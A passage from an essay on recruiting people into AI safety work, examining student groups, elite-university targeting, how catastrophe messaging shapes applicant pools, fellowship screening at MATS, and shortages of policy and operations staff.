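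The replies do support him on one point, since two of the people who replied already thought the problem was serious and apparently had not been approached by a recruiter. The first, a doctoral student in physics who commented on *The Field of AI Alignment*, thought AI was going to kill everyone and wanted to help, but had no lead except MATS and worried about ending up on the easy problems there. Some readers recommended MATS anyway, as a way to learn about the whole field, while one thought it would use up the student's energy on the wrong things. The second person, who had a Cambridge doctorate in string field theory, invited funders to get in touch.

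Another reader asked whether anyone had checked what happens when physics postdocs try the hard problems. Wentworth's evidence came from people at ILIAD, a 2024 conference on alignment theory, who attended because they already liked such problems. A fair trial would pay physicists and machine learning researchers with no previous interest in alignment to work on the same questions for a year, and have judges from both camps rate the results without knowing who produced them.

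## Should student recruitment concentrate on elite universities?

Student groups started with almost the opposite plan to Arkose's. In the summer of 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, then a Stanford undergraduate, announced a campus group called Stanford AI Alignment. His announcement included a diagram of a tree in which the soil was a broad group of students, the roots were the most promising of them, and the trunk was the pipeline into the field. He proposed to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some people considered the field disreputable.

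The *Washington Post* quoted this plan in July 2023, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. By then Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline for AI safety that included student groups, think tanks, prizes and YouTube channels. Its new fellowship offered an undergraduate group leader up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and up to $100,000 a year for the group's expenses. Two Stanford professors had received more than $1.5 million to start an institute on existential risks, and the institute sponsored Mukobi's group. In eighteen months, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

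The Harvard AI Safety Team grew out of a semester in which organisers handed out *The Precipice*, a book about human extinction, and ran reading groups and weekly dinners. The founders presented the group mainly as a place to do research, because they thought this attracted members and created a healthier atmosphere than talking about frightening things. In spring 2022 one organiser knew of 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, several of them effective altruism clubs, and by November there were about 30.

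In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its programme and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a small field-building nonprofit. Kairos offered each group an initial $500, a budget for later expenses, and regular calls with an experienced organiser. It offered personal stipends only to some graduate students. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years, and Pathfinder, its programme for student organisers, has grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026). Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. But those programmes include SPAR, the large remote research programme, so the figure doesn't show how many people came through student groups.

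### What the first groups achieved

The number of students who came encouraged organisers. At MIT, AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, with similar publicity efforts. Around two dozen participants had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience. At Georgia Tech, 33 people took an eight-week reading course on AI safety in spring 2022. About 30 of them had never had contact with the local effective altruism group, and about 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. The *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that a joint introductory course attracted over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote.

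The MIT comparison is good evidence that AI safety is easier to recruit for than effective altruism, but it covers only one university, so it is not evidence that MIT is a better place to recruit than Ohio State. The organiser who reported it also warned that AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether early enthusiasm would lead to careers.

Georgia Tech has published the most about what happened to participants later. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports over 160 applications for the introductory course in 2024–25. It estimates that more than 90% of the group's organisers and active members had taken the course, but fewer than 20% of those who took it became active members. In 2025–26 the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 359 applications for its technical and policy courses, fewer than half of them from undergraduates, and accepted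 169 people. Half of those on the technical course were still attending at the end. More than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs, some at selective places such as MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and METR.

Some of the 15 had joined the group in earlier years, so 15 out of 169 is not a success rate. The organisers also noticed that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on. The group may therefore have found people who were already inclined to do this work and helped them start sooner. If so, it was useful but added fewer people to the field than the number of placements.

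### How concentrated is ability?

The main argument for concentrating on elite universities is that a larger share of their students are very able. Critics reply that most very able students are elsewhere. Both can be true, because the first claim is about the share of elite university students who are very able, and the second is about the share of very able students who attend elite universities. Suppose 60% of the 10,000 students at elite universities could become good researchers, compared with 10% of the 200,000 students at other universities. A student at an elite university is then six times as likely to be a good prospect, but 77% of the good prospects are at other universities.

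*Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* makes the critics' case with scores on the SAT, the American admissions test. At about 50 colleges, at least a quarter of students score as well as the median student at Harvard or Princeton. At the University of Maryland, which was ranked 59th in the country, a quarter of students score at least 1460 out of 1600, compared with three-quarters at Harvard. But Maryland has about four times as many undergraduates, so more of its students score that high.

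Whether the number or the share of able students matters more depends on how a group recruits. Emailing every computer science student takes the same effort at a large university as at a small one, and the students who reply have selected themselves, so the number matters more. Georgia Tech's organisers hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people and consider them the most neglected tool that groups have. If an organiser has time for only four conversations, the share matters more, because it helps a lot if most of the candidates are strong.

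A reader of the SAT analysis objected that it sets the bar too low. Of about 40 people this reader knew who had attended olympiad training camps or been finalists in research contests, all but one or two had gone to top-ten universities. The SAT can't separate such people from the merely very good, because thousands of students get close to full marks. But someone's acquaintances are a poor sample, and other readers looked up where highly successful people had been undergraduates:

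| | Top-10 US university | Other US university | Outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, over 20 years | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 97 founders of start-ups worth over $10 billion | 19 | 32 | 46 |
| 22 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics since 2002 | 1 | 0 | 21 |

Among those who studied in the United States, 27% of the Turing Award winners and 37% of the founders went to the top ten universities, which teach fewer than 1% of American undergraduates. Outstanding people are therefore much more common there, though most of them went elsewhere. A famous degree may also have helped some of them succeed, particularly the founders, who had to persuade investors. The Turing Award usually goes to people who were students decades ago. Half of the founders under 35 who had studied in the United States had gone to MIT or Stanford, which suggests that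 talent, or access to investors, has become more concentrated since then.

Admissions offices miss many strong applicants. The SAT article makes a rough guess, based on one high school's records, that only about 35% of the school's highest scorers would get into at least one of Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford if they applied to all five. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that all five rejected him in 1997, when he was 15 and had a perfect SAT score and a single-author paper at a major conference. He now teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, where almost every year he meets undergraduates he "would've been thrilled to have at MIT".

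### Does prestige predict research output?

SAT scores indicate who could get into a university, not who will do good research. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of where computer scientists trained from that of where they worked. They had career records for 2,453 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. These professors had more than 200,000 publications between them.

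Way and colleagues first paired professors who worked at similarly prestigious universities but had taken their doctorates at more and less prestigious ones. In their first five years in the job, the professors with the more prestigious doctorates published no more papers than their counterparts but received an average of 301 more citations. The researchers then paired professors with similar training and earlier output who worked at more and less prestigious universities. The professor at the more prestigious university published 5.1 more papers over five years and received 344 more citations on average, although the median advantage in citations was only 112.

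| What differed within each pair | Extra papers in five years | Extra citations in five years | Pairs in which the person from the more prestigious university published more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of the doctorate | No significant difference | 301 | 52.1% |
| Prestige of the workplace | 5.1 | 344 | 57.4% |

Once a recruiter knows where a computer scientist works, knowing which university granted their doctorate does little to help predict how much they will publish. However, the study includes only people who became professors. As with the basketball players in the discussion of selection, someone who got the same job with a less prestigious doctorate may have been unusually good in other ways. Way and colleagues found no significant link between the prestige of people's doctorates and how much they had published before they were hired, so any such advantage would have to lie in something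 other than their publication count. The study also provides no direct evidence about undergraduates.

Funding for staff may explain much of the workplace's effect on research output. *Young Male and Female Scientists (2023)* describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of 78,000 academics in 25 disciplines, including 778 who changed university in mid-career. The study attributed the higher output of elite universities to their larger supply of funded doctoral students and postdocs, not to differences in talent. If AI safety is similar, a good student from an ordinary university who joins a well-funded research group could do as well as one from Stanford. This is an argument for recruiting from many universities and spending money on good workplaces.

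The case for elite universities is stronger if the aim is influence. Way and colleagues note that the prestige of someone's doctorate strongly affects where they get their first academic job, and that job then affects how much they publish and how often others cite them. A recruiter who wants professors at leading departments in ten years would therefore do well to look among students at leading departments now, even if those students are no more talented than others.

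### Nearby researchers and scarce organisers

Supporters of concentrating on elite universities also point out that students learn research faster when they can meet researchers. People with experience of AI safety research led all 13 reading groups at Harvard and MIT. At Georgia Tech, organisers struggled for years to find mentors because no professor was actively interested. They tried supervising projects themselves, but expected only two of six to produce anything publishable. The University of Chicago's group has had more success with experienced students as research managers, supported by a little outside mentoring.

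But a university's rank is a poor guide to whether it has such researchers. Mukobi thought that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley, where some younger professors worked on alignment. A group can also get professors at its own university involved. Georgia Tech's organisers talked to about eight professors in 2025–26, and at least six verbally committed to contributing to a research centre on AI safety. The dean of computing has allowed the centre to go ahead. If the organisers had followed Mukobi's plan to avoid sceptical professors, they would not have had some of these conversations.

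Remote mentoring helps students outside elite universities, but it has become much more competitive. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 applicants.

Organisers are scarce too, which seems a good reason to send paid staff, who can move, where they will find the most talent. But most organisers are students, and a student at Penn State can't run a group at Princeton. Kairos now plans to fund regional organisers who each support several groups, and it will have to decide which regions come first. A member of the German effective altruism community said that outreach was harder in Germany, which has no elite university and so no obvious campus to visit, and that most German members had found the movement online.

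### How the strategy looks from outside

The *Post*'s reporter described wealthy donors "recruiting an army of elite college students", with free books, paid travel and leadership roles for inexperienced graduates. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course on human extinction, said that the students' online forums substituted for peer review and left academia out. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics work, said that the movement had hijacked the conversation about AI's harms. Her complaint was about priorities and would apply equally to a movement of community college students. But money and famous campuses make it easier to portray the movement as a rich clique with strange beliefs. When the reporter mentioned that some people found it cultish, Mukobi said he understood the concern.

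One member of the effective altruism movement called its focus on elite universities "sickening" and thought the movement needed communicators and organisers more than people with high test scores. Another replied that elite universities are full of lucky people, and that persuading lucky people to help others is a good use of limited time, provided everyone else feels welcome. A third pointed out that limited funds can justify a cutoff, but can't by themselves justify spending far more on the universities just above it than on those just below. To defend that, a funder has to believe either that ability drops sharply at the cutoff or that employers and governments act as if it does. The SAT data count against the first belief. The second is more plausible, but a funder who relies on it is taking advantage of a prejudice.

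Concentrating recruitment on a few universities may also reinforce itself. Groups at four universities stood out in Open Phil's 2020 survey, but Open Phil's advisers had chosen whom to survey. If graduates of the same few universities become the next advisers and grantmakers, they will know most about the groups they came from and may trust their members more easily. Those groups will then keep producing the results that look best, partly because they get the most money and attention.

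### Where the groups are now

Even in the United States, many highly ranked universities have no AI safety group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, reported in 2026 that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one, and that some 200,000 students attended top-30 universities without one. Neither the University of Pennsylvania, an Ivy League member, nor New York University has a group, although in 2023 the *Post* listed New York University among the campuses with one. Groups can disappear because they depend on a few students who soon graduate.

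The initiative looks for students who could start groups, then helps them recruit co-organisers and apply to Pathfinder. Its organisers think groups have been rare because founding one required an unlikely combination. A student had to have heard of AI safety with nobody at their university to introduce it, know that support existed, and be willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. Broad outreach can help students hear of AI safety. For example, a student at Tulane who has watched several of Robert Miles's videos may be a suitable founder. The initiative searches Reddit, Discord and Twitter for such people.

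The initiative's expansion still follows the rankings. Its 36 priority schools include Duke, Vanderbilt and Johns Hopkins, ten small liberal arts colleges such as Williams and Pomona, and large public universities such as Ohio State and Texas A&M. They also include Howard and Spelman, two leading historically Black institutions. The list goes well beyond the campuses where the movement began but includes hardly any of the universities most Americans attend. The organisers cite Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as examples of strong groups outside the highest tier, which is a reason to doubt that rank should decide which universities to approach first. They could test this by choosing at random which of the 36 to approach first, then comparing fellowship applications from those universities and the rest a year or two later.

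### Students outside the United States and Britain

The strongest evidence that talent goes to waste comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented competitors from rich countries. According to the University of Bath's summary of the study, much of the gap arises because they are much less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. The researchers estimated that avoiding such losses could raise mathematical output by 10% measured in publications and 17% measured in citations.

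Recruiters could also use olympiad results to target people without relying on the name of a university. The MIT organiser counted competition winners as a sign of the group's success, but a recruiter could write to winners directly, wherever they live. The winners would still need somewhere to train. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science (2026)* finds that foreign-trained academics at American universities publish 0.89 more papers a year than colleagues at the same institution, in the same field and at the same rank, and about as many papers in the most-cited 1%. These academics had already got jobs in America, so the result doesn't predict how well the average foreign student would do.

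AI safety has a few programmes for students in other countries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town, run by AI Safety South Africa, in which ten fellows worked with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere. ML4Good runs training camps in several parts of the world and asks applicants to choose the one in their own region, partly to build local communities (*Autumn '26 Re-application*, 2026). In a comment on *AI safety university organizing*, a founder of a group at the University of Buenos Aires reported that a faculty member had emailed students for the group and attended most sessions. The founder also reported that most participants did the reading but almost none did the exercises.

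These reports cover attendance, and none gives the number of people who went on to work in AI safety. They do show that a group or fellowship can find both students and mentors far from California. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative began with American universities because its organisers were few, knew American campuses and thought the United States had the most influence over AI. When asked about this, they said they were moving towards working globally and already accepted leads from other countries.

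### Are clubs the right instrument?

In 2022 one person involved in student organising argued for recruiting at universities without relying on clubs. Recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a small safety laboratory, had drawn about 100 applicants per place. In their view, a club would be hard to sustain if fewer than 1% of its members could get jobs in the field, and its organisers would spend much of their time on socials and room bookings. They thought organisers could achieve more by sending interested students to a central online course and to workshops shared between universities.

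An organiser at Georgia Tech replied that the ratio of 100 to one was partly due to job advertisements that listed few firm requirements and so attracted unqualified people. General AI clubs also thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because many clubs mainly taught the same course that the central programme taught online.

MATS ranked the AI Safety Fundamentals courses above student groups as a source of applicants, which supports relying on the central course. But a student who hears of the course from a campus group might name either. The Georgia Tech group's experience supports meeting in person. About 40 people joined its self-study groups, which offered mentoring only on request, and only two still work with the organisers. The group has replaced these with two- or three-hour workshops, and it now prioritises in-person places on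 its introductory course because people seem more likely to keep coming.

The group's best stories also began with a meal or a conversation. One student went to dinner with an organiser, became an organiser within about a week, did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. An online course would probably not have led to that dinner, though a student with such initiative might have found another way into the field.

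Kairos, which supports both kinds of programme, has found that short in-person workshops are the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to start working on it full-time. It planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. A campus group could introduce many students to the subject and send the few most committed to a workshop, so it would not need to train them all itself.

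Kairos has also become keener on students because it now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to start contributing, not one to three years as it previously thought. This makes student recruitment much more attractive to anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. But the estimate covers only people Kairos had picked out as exceptional, and some of them moved quickly by dropping out of university. A University of Chicago organiser thought that a first-year student with no research experience would need at least three years to reach an organisation doing good research, even with the group's help.

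## Do warnings of catastrophe change who enters the field?

Campus groups and fellowships have to decide whether to mention extinction in their advertising. The Harvard AI Safety Team chose to emphasise research instead. Others want blunter advertising, partly to put off applicants who only want a good job.

A message can change people's minds, but it also affects which of them apply. Suppose 10,000 students see a poster, and 2,000 of them already worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the poster warns of extinction, perhaps 2% of the worried students and 0.1% of the others apply, which makes 40 worried applicants and 8 others. If it offers machine learning projects instead, perhaps 0.5% of each group apply, which makes 10 worried applicants and 40 others. Each poster brings in about 50 people, but worried students make up 83% of the first group and 20% of the second, even if neither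 poster changed anyone's mind.

Applicants' motives and skill are separate from their beliefs. A student who thinks extinction is likely may apply because the research is interesting, while one who puts the risk at 2% may apply out of duty. If worried students are as able as the rest, the two posters attract equally able people. But if a warning deters half of the good applicants and attracts nobody in their place, the fellowship has fewer to choose from. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 50 places, halving the pool lowers the fellows' average quality from 1.03 to 0.88 standard deviations above the average applicant.

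At the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares found that the median participant put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at roughly 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Harvard participants had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Still, newcomers arrived about as worried as everyone else, so the event seems to have attracted people who were already worried, not just those who had read about the subject. It attracted few likely recruits. Of the 89 people who answered both of the event's surveys, four were undergraduates, nine were graduate students or postdocs, and 13 had retired.

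### What machine learning researchers liked to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a small, early test of how technical people respond to different framings of AI safety. For this pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns randomly selected machine learning researchers who had published at three leading conferences. About 28 of these researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and scored each from one to seven for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

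The researchers' favourite was the opening of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of the risks came second, and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers came third. The bottom three were introductions by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, all well liked within effective altruism. Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, the researchers repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

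The same researchers rated every piece, in a fixed order and with the authors' names attached. The three least popular pieces came directly after Steinhardt's, the favourite, so they may have suffered by comparison. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because Gates's talk was second to last and did well. The exact order at the top means little, since one reader calculated that the gap in liking between Steinhardt (5.7) and Gates (5.4) could easily be due to chance. Another suspected that the researchers were responding to status, and would have found the same argument deep from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger. Gates agreed that status mattered but didn't have the money or the access to researchers to test it by swapping the names.

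Several readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* raised a more basic objection, that the researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's posts because they barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One reader pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gates's talk was about alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second. But Gates mostly reported what other researchers had said, including their objections, so a sceptic could enjoy the talk without accepting the argument.

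The study also didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind or would consider working on safety, and researchers may like a text without changing their careers. One reader defended gentle introductions anyway, because people who start thinking about the subject may reach the frightening conclusion on their own months later. Another was alarmed by this and thought the field should choose arguments because they are true, not because people like them. Gates thought a great deal depended on whether researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. If they don't, a field-builder can recruit them with Steinhardt's posts alone.

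Severin Field's newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. These were an explanation of why alignment is a problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology in general; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Participants were slightly more concerned after reading, but neither the change nor the differences between passages were statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible.

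Field also found that experts familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. The correlation may equally arise because people who are worried by the first argument they hear go on to read more. If so, teaching sceptics the vocabulary won't change many minds.

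Neither study measured who applies for anything. A fellowship could do that by randomly showing half of its audience an advertisement about catastrophe and the other half one about research, then comparing the applications. There is even less evidence about skill. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew less than other experts about some advanced machine learning concepts, but there seem to have been only about seven, mostly from one fellowship, and the comparison group was mainly published conference authors. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that people most alert to catastrophe tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, and so are less likely to start organisations. He gives no data, and describes the essay as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

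### Leaving university out of fear

A frightening message may also lead people to give up more to join the field. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* summarises a *Forbes* report from August 2025 about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AI would kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return. Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club, sympathised, but for a different reason. He thought AI might automate most careers within five or six years, so each year at university would take time away from an already short career. That argument could also persuade people who don't fear extinction.

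This is an anecdote about one student and a sympathiser. It doesn't show how many students have left or how they fared, and someone who dropped out and found no work in AI safety would be less likely to appear in such an article. If powerful AI takes longer than Blair expects, she will have given up her degree because of a mistaken forecast, while the people who warned her will have lost nothing. Recruiters therefore have reason to be careful about how confidently they tell teenagers when powerful AI will arrive.

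The evidence about the emotional burden is also anecdotal. The forum post *People working on x risks what emotionally motivates you* asks how people cope if they are afraid of taking on responsibility for very large problems. One person replied, half-jokingly, that their motivation was 50% status, 45% curiosity and 5% concern about consequences. If that is at all typical, many people in the field don't work in dread, but one half-joking reply can't show how common distress or burnout is among newcomers.

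### Offering a career instead

A former head of marketing for Columbia University's effective altruism group thought its posters offered students nothing they wanted. One poster invited them to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but not talented machine learning students. The former head of marketing thought those students would rather build their careers than have philosophical discussions.

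The proposed model was ML @ Berkeley, a club of 50 students who each spend 15 unpaid hours a week on machine learning projects and courses. The club accepts about 7% of applicants. Students join because some projects become published papers and they want to work with other ambitious people. An AI safety group at the University of Southern California had tried something similar, adding many technical projects to its introduction to AI risk. In its first semester it attracted 30 students, all with strong backgrounds in machine learning.

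This result is promising, but it comes from one campus, with no comparison group and no record of what the 30 students did next. A similar programme at Oxford required students to take an introductory safety course before joining a research project. An organiser who knew of the programme explained that machine learning students are very keen to get research projects. Without the course, many places might go to people who mainly want to make AI more powerful, and the group would in effect be training people to work against its aims.

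The former Columbia organiser suggested replacing the course with a research training programme of papers and coding assignments, during which organisers could see how much each student cared about safety. The former organiser also expected dinners with safety researchers and frequent conversation about risk to account for most of the change in students' attitudes. If that's right, a club can recruit for skill first and let concern develop later. The rise in newcomers' estimates at the Harvard event is only weak evidence for this, because those newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, unlike students who join a club to publish papers.

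### Pay and prestige

As a fellowship becomes better paid and more respected, people who care little about AI risk have more reason to apply. Most people who care a great deal would have applied already, so the average applicant becomes less concerned even if the number of concerned applicants stays the same. Whether the average fellow also becomes less concerned depends on whether the fellowship can tell who is concerned. If it can't judge motives at all, its fellows will be no more concerned on average than its applicants, even if it judges their code well.

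In 2023 MATS described its ideal applicant as strongly motivated to work on alignment, particularly to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. But by late 2025 it was inviting people on its home page to launch a career in AI alignment and security. Many alumni say it strengthened their CVs, but that may not be why they applied. Willingness to come without a stipend isn't a good test of motives either, because a committed person may not be able to afford months without pay.

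In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution, since fellowships and funders can keep their standards high and forums can moderate what people post. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that rejected applicants don't simply go away, and that some will feel the field owes them something and learn to imitate whatever selectors are looking for. In the worst case, he wrote, they will organise to weaken the selectors' judgement. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants at MATS, but that it might come later.

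Habryka, like others, also complained that MATS fellows no longer understood the danger, and said this was true of half of them. Kidd disputed this from his own experience, but agreed that the average fellow now spends more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, which he considered a good thing. MATS had run workshops and reading groups on strategy, but fellows showed less interest in them than in its seminars. One participant in cohort 8 polled the others about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found that a significant minority seemed to have ordered it before publication. This suggests that those fellows had some interest in extinction, but not that they could explain the book's argument.

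Nobody in this exchange produced a test of what fellows understand. Mentors' ratings of fellows' knowledge can't measure this, because they mostly reflect the mentor's overall impression of the fellow. MATS could ask each cohort to explain the main arguments in writing, without internet access, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which cohort wrote them.

### Does it matter why people join?

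Kidd and Habryka disagree at least as much about what makes a good recruit as about the facts. Kidd said that MATS mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research, and that he regards this as a strength. Some participants in a related discussion agreed. They argued that someone can build good software for alignment research out of curiosity or pride in the work without believing that AI threatens humanity, and that senior researchers already have more ideas than they can pursue.

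One objection is that people motivated by curiosity and pride could satisfy both more easily, and for more money, by helping to build powerful AI. Fellows choose their own jobs after the programme and are not required to work on safety. One commenter therefore considered motivation "by far the best steering tool we have". This argument is strongest for beginners, who have most of their career choices ahead of them, and weaker for an engineer contracted to build one particular tool.

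A mentor suggested that concern about extinction is partly a proxy for something more useful, the desire to understand deeply how intelligence works. The mentor had found most projects at a recent MATS poster session fairly shallow. Fellows need finished work to show employers, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. So this mentor had begun choosing people who seemed happy to sit and think for three months. An applicant with no technical background replied that they had struggled to find mentors who wanted that. If the mentor is right, an advertisement that emphasizes careers could attract the wrong people, even if they are able and worried about AI.

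How much harm a badly motivated recruit does also depends on where they end up. A commenter imagined 10,000 people making AI more powerful and 1,000 working on safety. If a fellowship sent 500 graduates to each side, the ratio would still improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But the ratio would get no worse even if ten of every eleven graduates went to work on making AI more powerful, which suggests that it understates the harm. Anyone who thinks safety researchers mainly need more time would consider it seriously harmful to add 500 people to that work, unless they would have taken the same jobs anyway.

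MATS's alumni survey can't show how often this happens, because the published figures don't separate safety jobs at leading AI companies from other jobs there. Depending on the cohort, between 50% and 100% of respondents said they worked at one of these companies, and most also said they worked at an AI safety organisation, so the categories evidently overlap.

### Screening for beliefs

Some people want to use the frightening message to screen applicants. A former MATS fellow suggested putting a warning on the website that AI could kill literally everyone, so that applicants who mainly want a line on their CV would look elsewhere. The warning might put some of them off, but careerists can easily ignore it, and capable researchers who think extinction unlikely may conclude that the programme isn't serious. The former fellow also proposed an offline test with questions such as why training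 by trial and error might lead a system to seek power. A critic pointed out that applicants could learn the answers without caring about them. They would still at least know the arguments when they arrived.

MATS has tried a milder version. For the summer 2026 round, it asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' choices:

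| Applicants, by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share on at least one mentor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

If MATS had rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants without reading their applications, it would have lost about 17 of the 188 people mentors chose. The score is therefore an easy way to reduce the number of applications, but a poor way to pick fellows, since mentors did not choose 85% of even the highest-scoring fifth. An applicant mentors chose had a higher score than one they didn't 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among applicants for empirical research who had reached the mentors, the figure was 61%. MATS attributes most of the effect to the earlier stages of selection, but the two figures are close and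 their margins of error overlap.

Counting the kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, was almost useless, at 53%. Someone with one serious project can get the same count as someone with several superficial credentials.

A high score on the ranking question could mean that an applicant understands the risks, happens to share MATS's priorities, or guessed what MATS wanted to read, but it doesn't establish their motive. The question also penalises informed people who disagree with the reference order, which could narrow the range of views in the field. Even so, MATS is increasingly interested in such screening. When planning its autumn 2026 round, it chose to study the effect of applicants' commitment to its mission, and an internal memo by Chris Ackerman argued for filtering on that commitment more aggressively. When MATS wrote up its analysis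 in May 2026, the summer programme had only just begun and there were no mentor ratings to compare with the scores. It will take several more years to learn whether high scorers are more likely to stay in safety work.

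## Does broad outreach bring in policy staff, operators and public support?

Nearly all the evidence on recruitment concerns technical researchers, whom recruiters can find through their papers and train in existing fellowships. AI safety organisations also need people who know how a bill gets through Congress, who have run a finance team, or who can judge a grant proposal. Most of these people learned their skills over several years at work, so conclusions about recruiting researchers may not apply to them.

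The difference is clearest in policy. Employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 said that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. They thought people learn political timing and how to work across party lines from mentors and government internships, and can't learn these skills from reading alone. MATS did only a few of these interviews.

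*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs* (2026) analyses three years of AI safety postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, which tags each job with its main skills. Research was tagged in 43% of postings, policy in 24% and operations in 19%. Among 349 leadership jobs, 52% were tagged with management, 36% with operations, 34% with policy and only 9% with research. A director may still need to understand research even if the job isn't tagged with it, and the postings don't show whether employers found the people they wanted.

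Recruiters can also make lists of congressional staff or charity finance directors, so these differences don't automatically favour broad outreach. In the last quarter of 2025, the headhunting service at 80,000 Hours produced 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager hadn't known about and then contacted. But a finance director who has listened to a few podcasts about AI safety may be less likely to ignore a hiring manager's message than one who has never heard of it.

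### Where the shortages are

The field-builder who reviewed the talent pipeline in April 2026 read every post and document on hiring needs she could find from about the previous three years. She found shortages in several kinds of work, but the evidence was uneven.

She counted 15 to 20 policy fellowships and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few had accepted fewer people than they had room for. Many policy jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Unpublished data suggested that employers most wanted experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and policy. But the fullest public account she found of what policy organisations need dated from 2023, and she wrote that almost nothing current was public. She was less certain about policy than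 about anything else in the review, and had been in AI safety for only four months.

Barnes and Todd's survey of 38 leaders partly fills that gap. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists people with policy experience among the hires employers struggle to find, along with excellent chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. It doesn't report how many leaders named each group.

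In operations, the shortage depends on the job. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, an announcement by Kairos and Constellation, a centre that hosts AI safety researchers, distinguishes "hard ops" from "soft ops". Hard ops covers finance, law and human resources, which professionals from any industry can usually handle. Soft ops includes running programmes and managing talent, which Kairos and Constellation think requires knowing the field well. Senior operators are especially scarce. According to the April review, employers can usually find committed juniors or experienced people with little attachment to the mission, but rarely someone both experienced and committed. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which employers named senior management and operations as the hardest jobs to fill, and mentions a nonprofit that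 plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year.

Hardly anyone outside AI safety has field-building experience. Student organisers are the obvious candidates, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs usually pay better.

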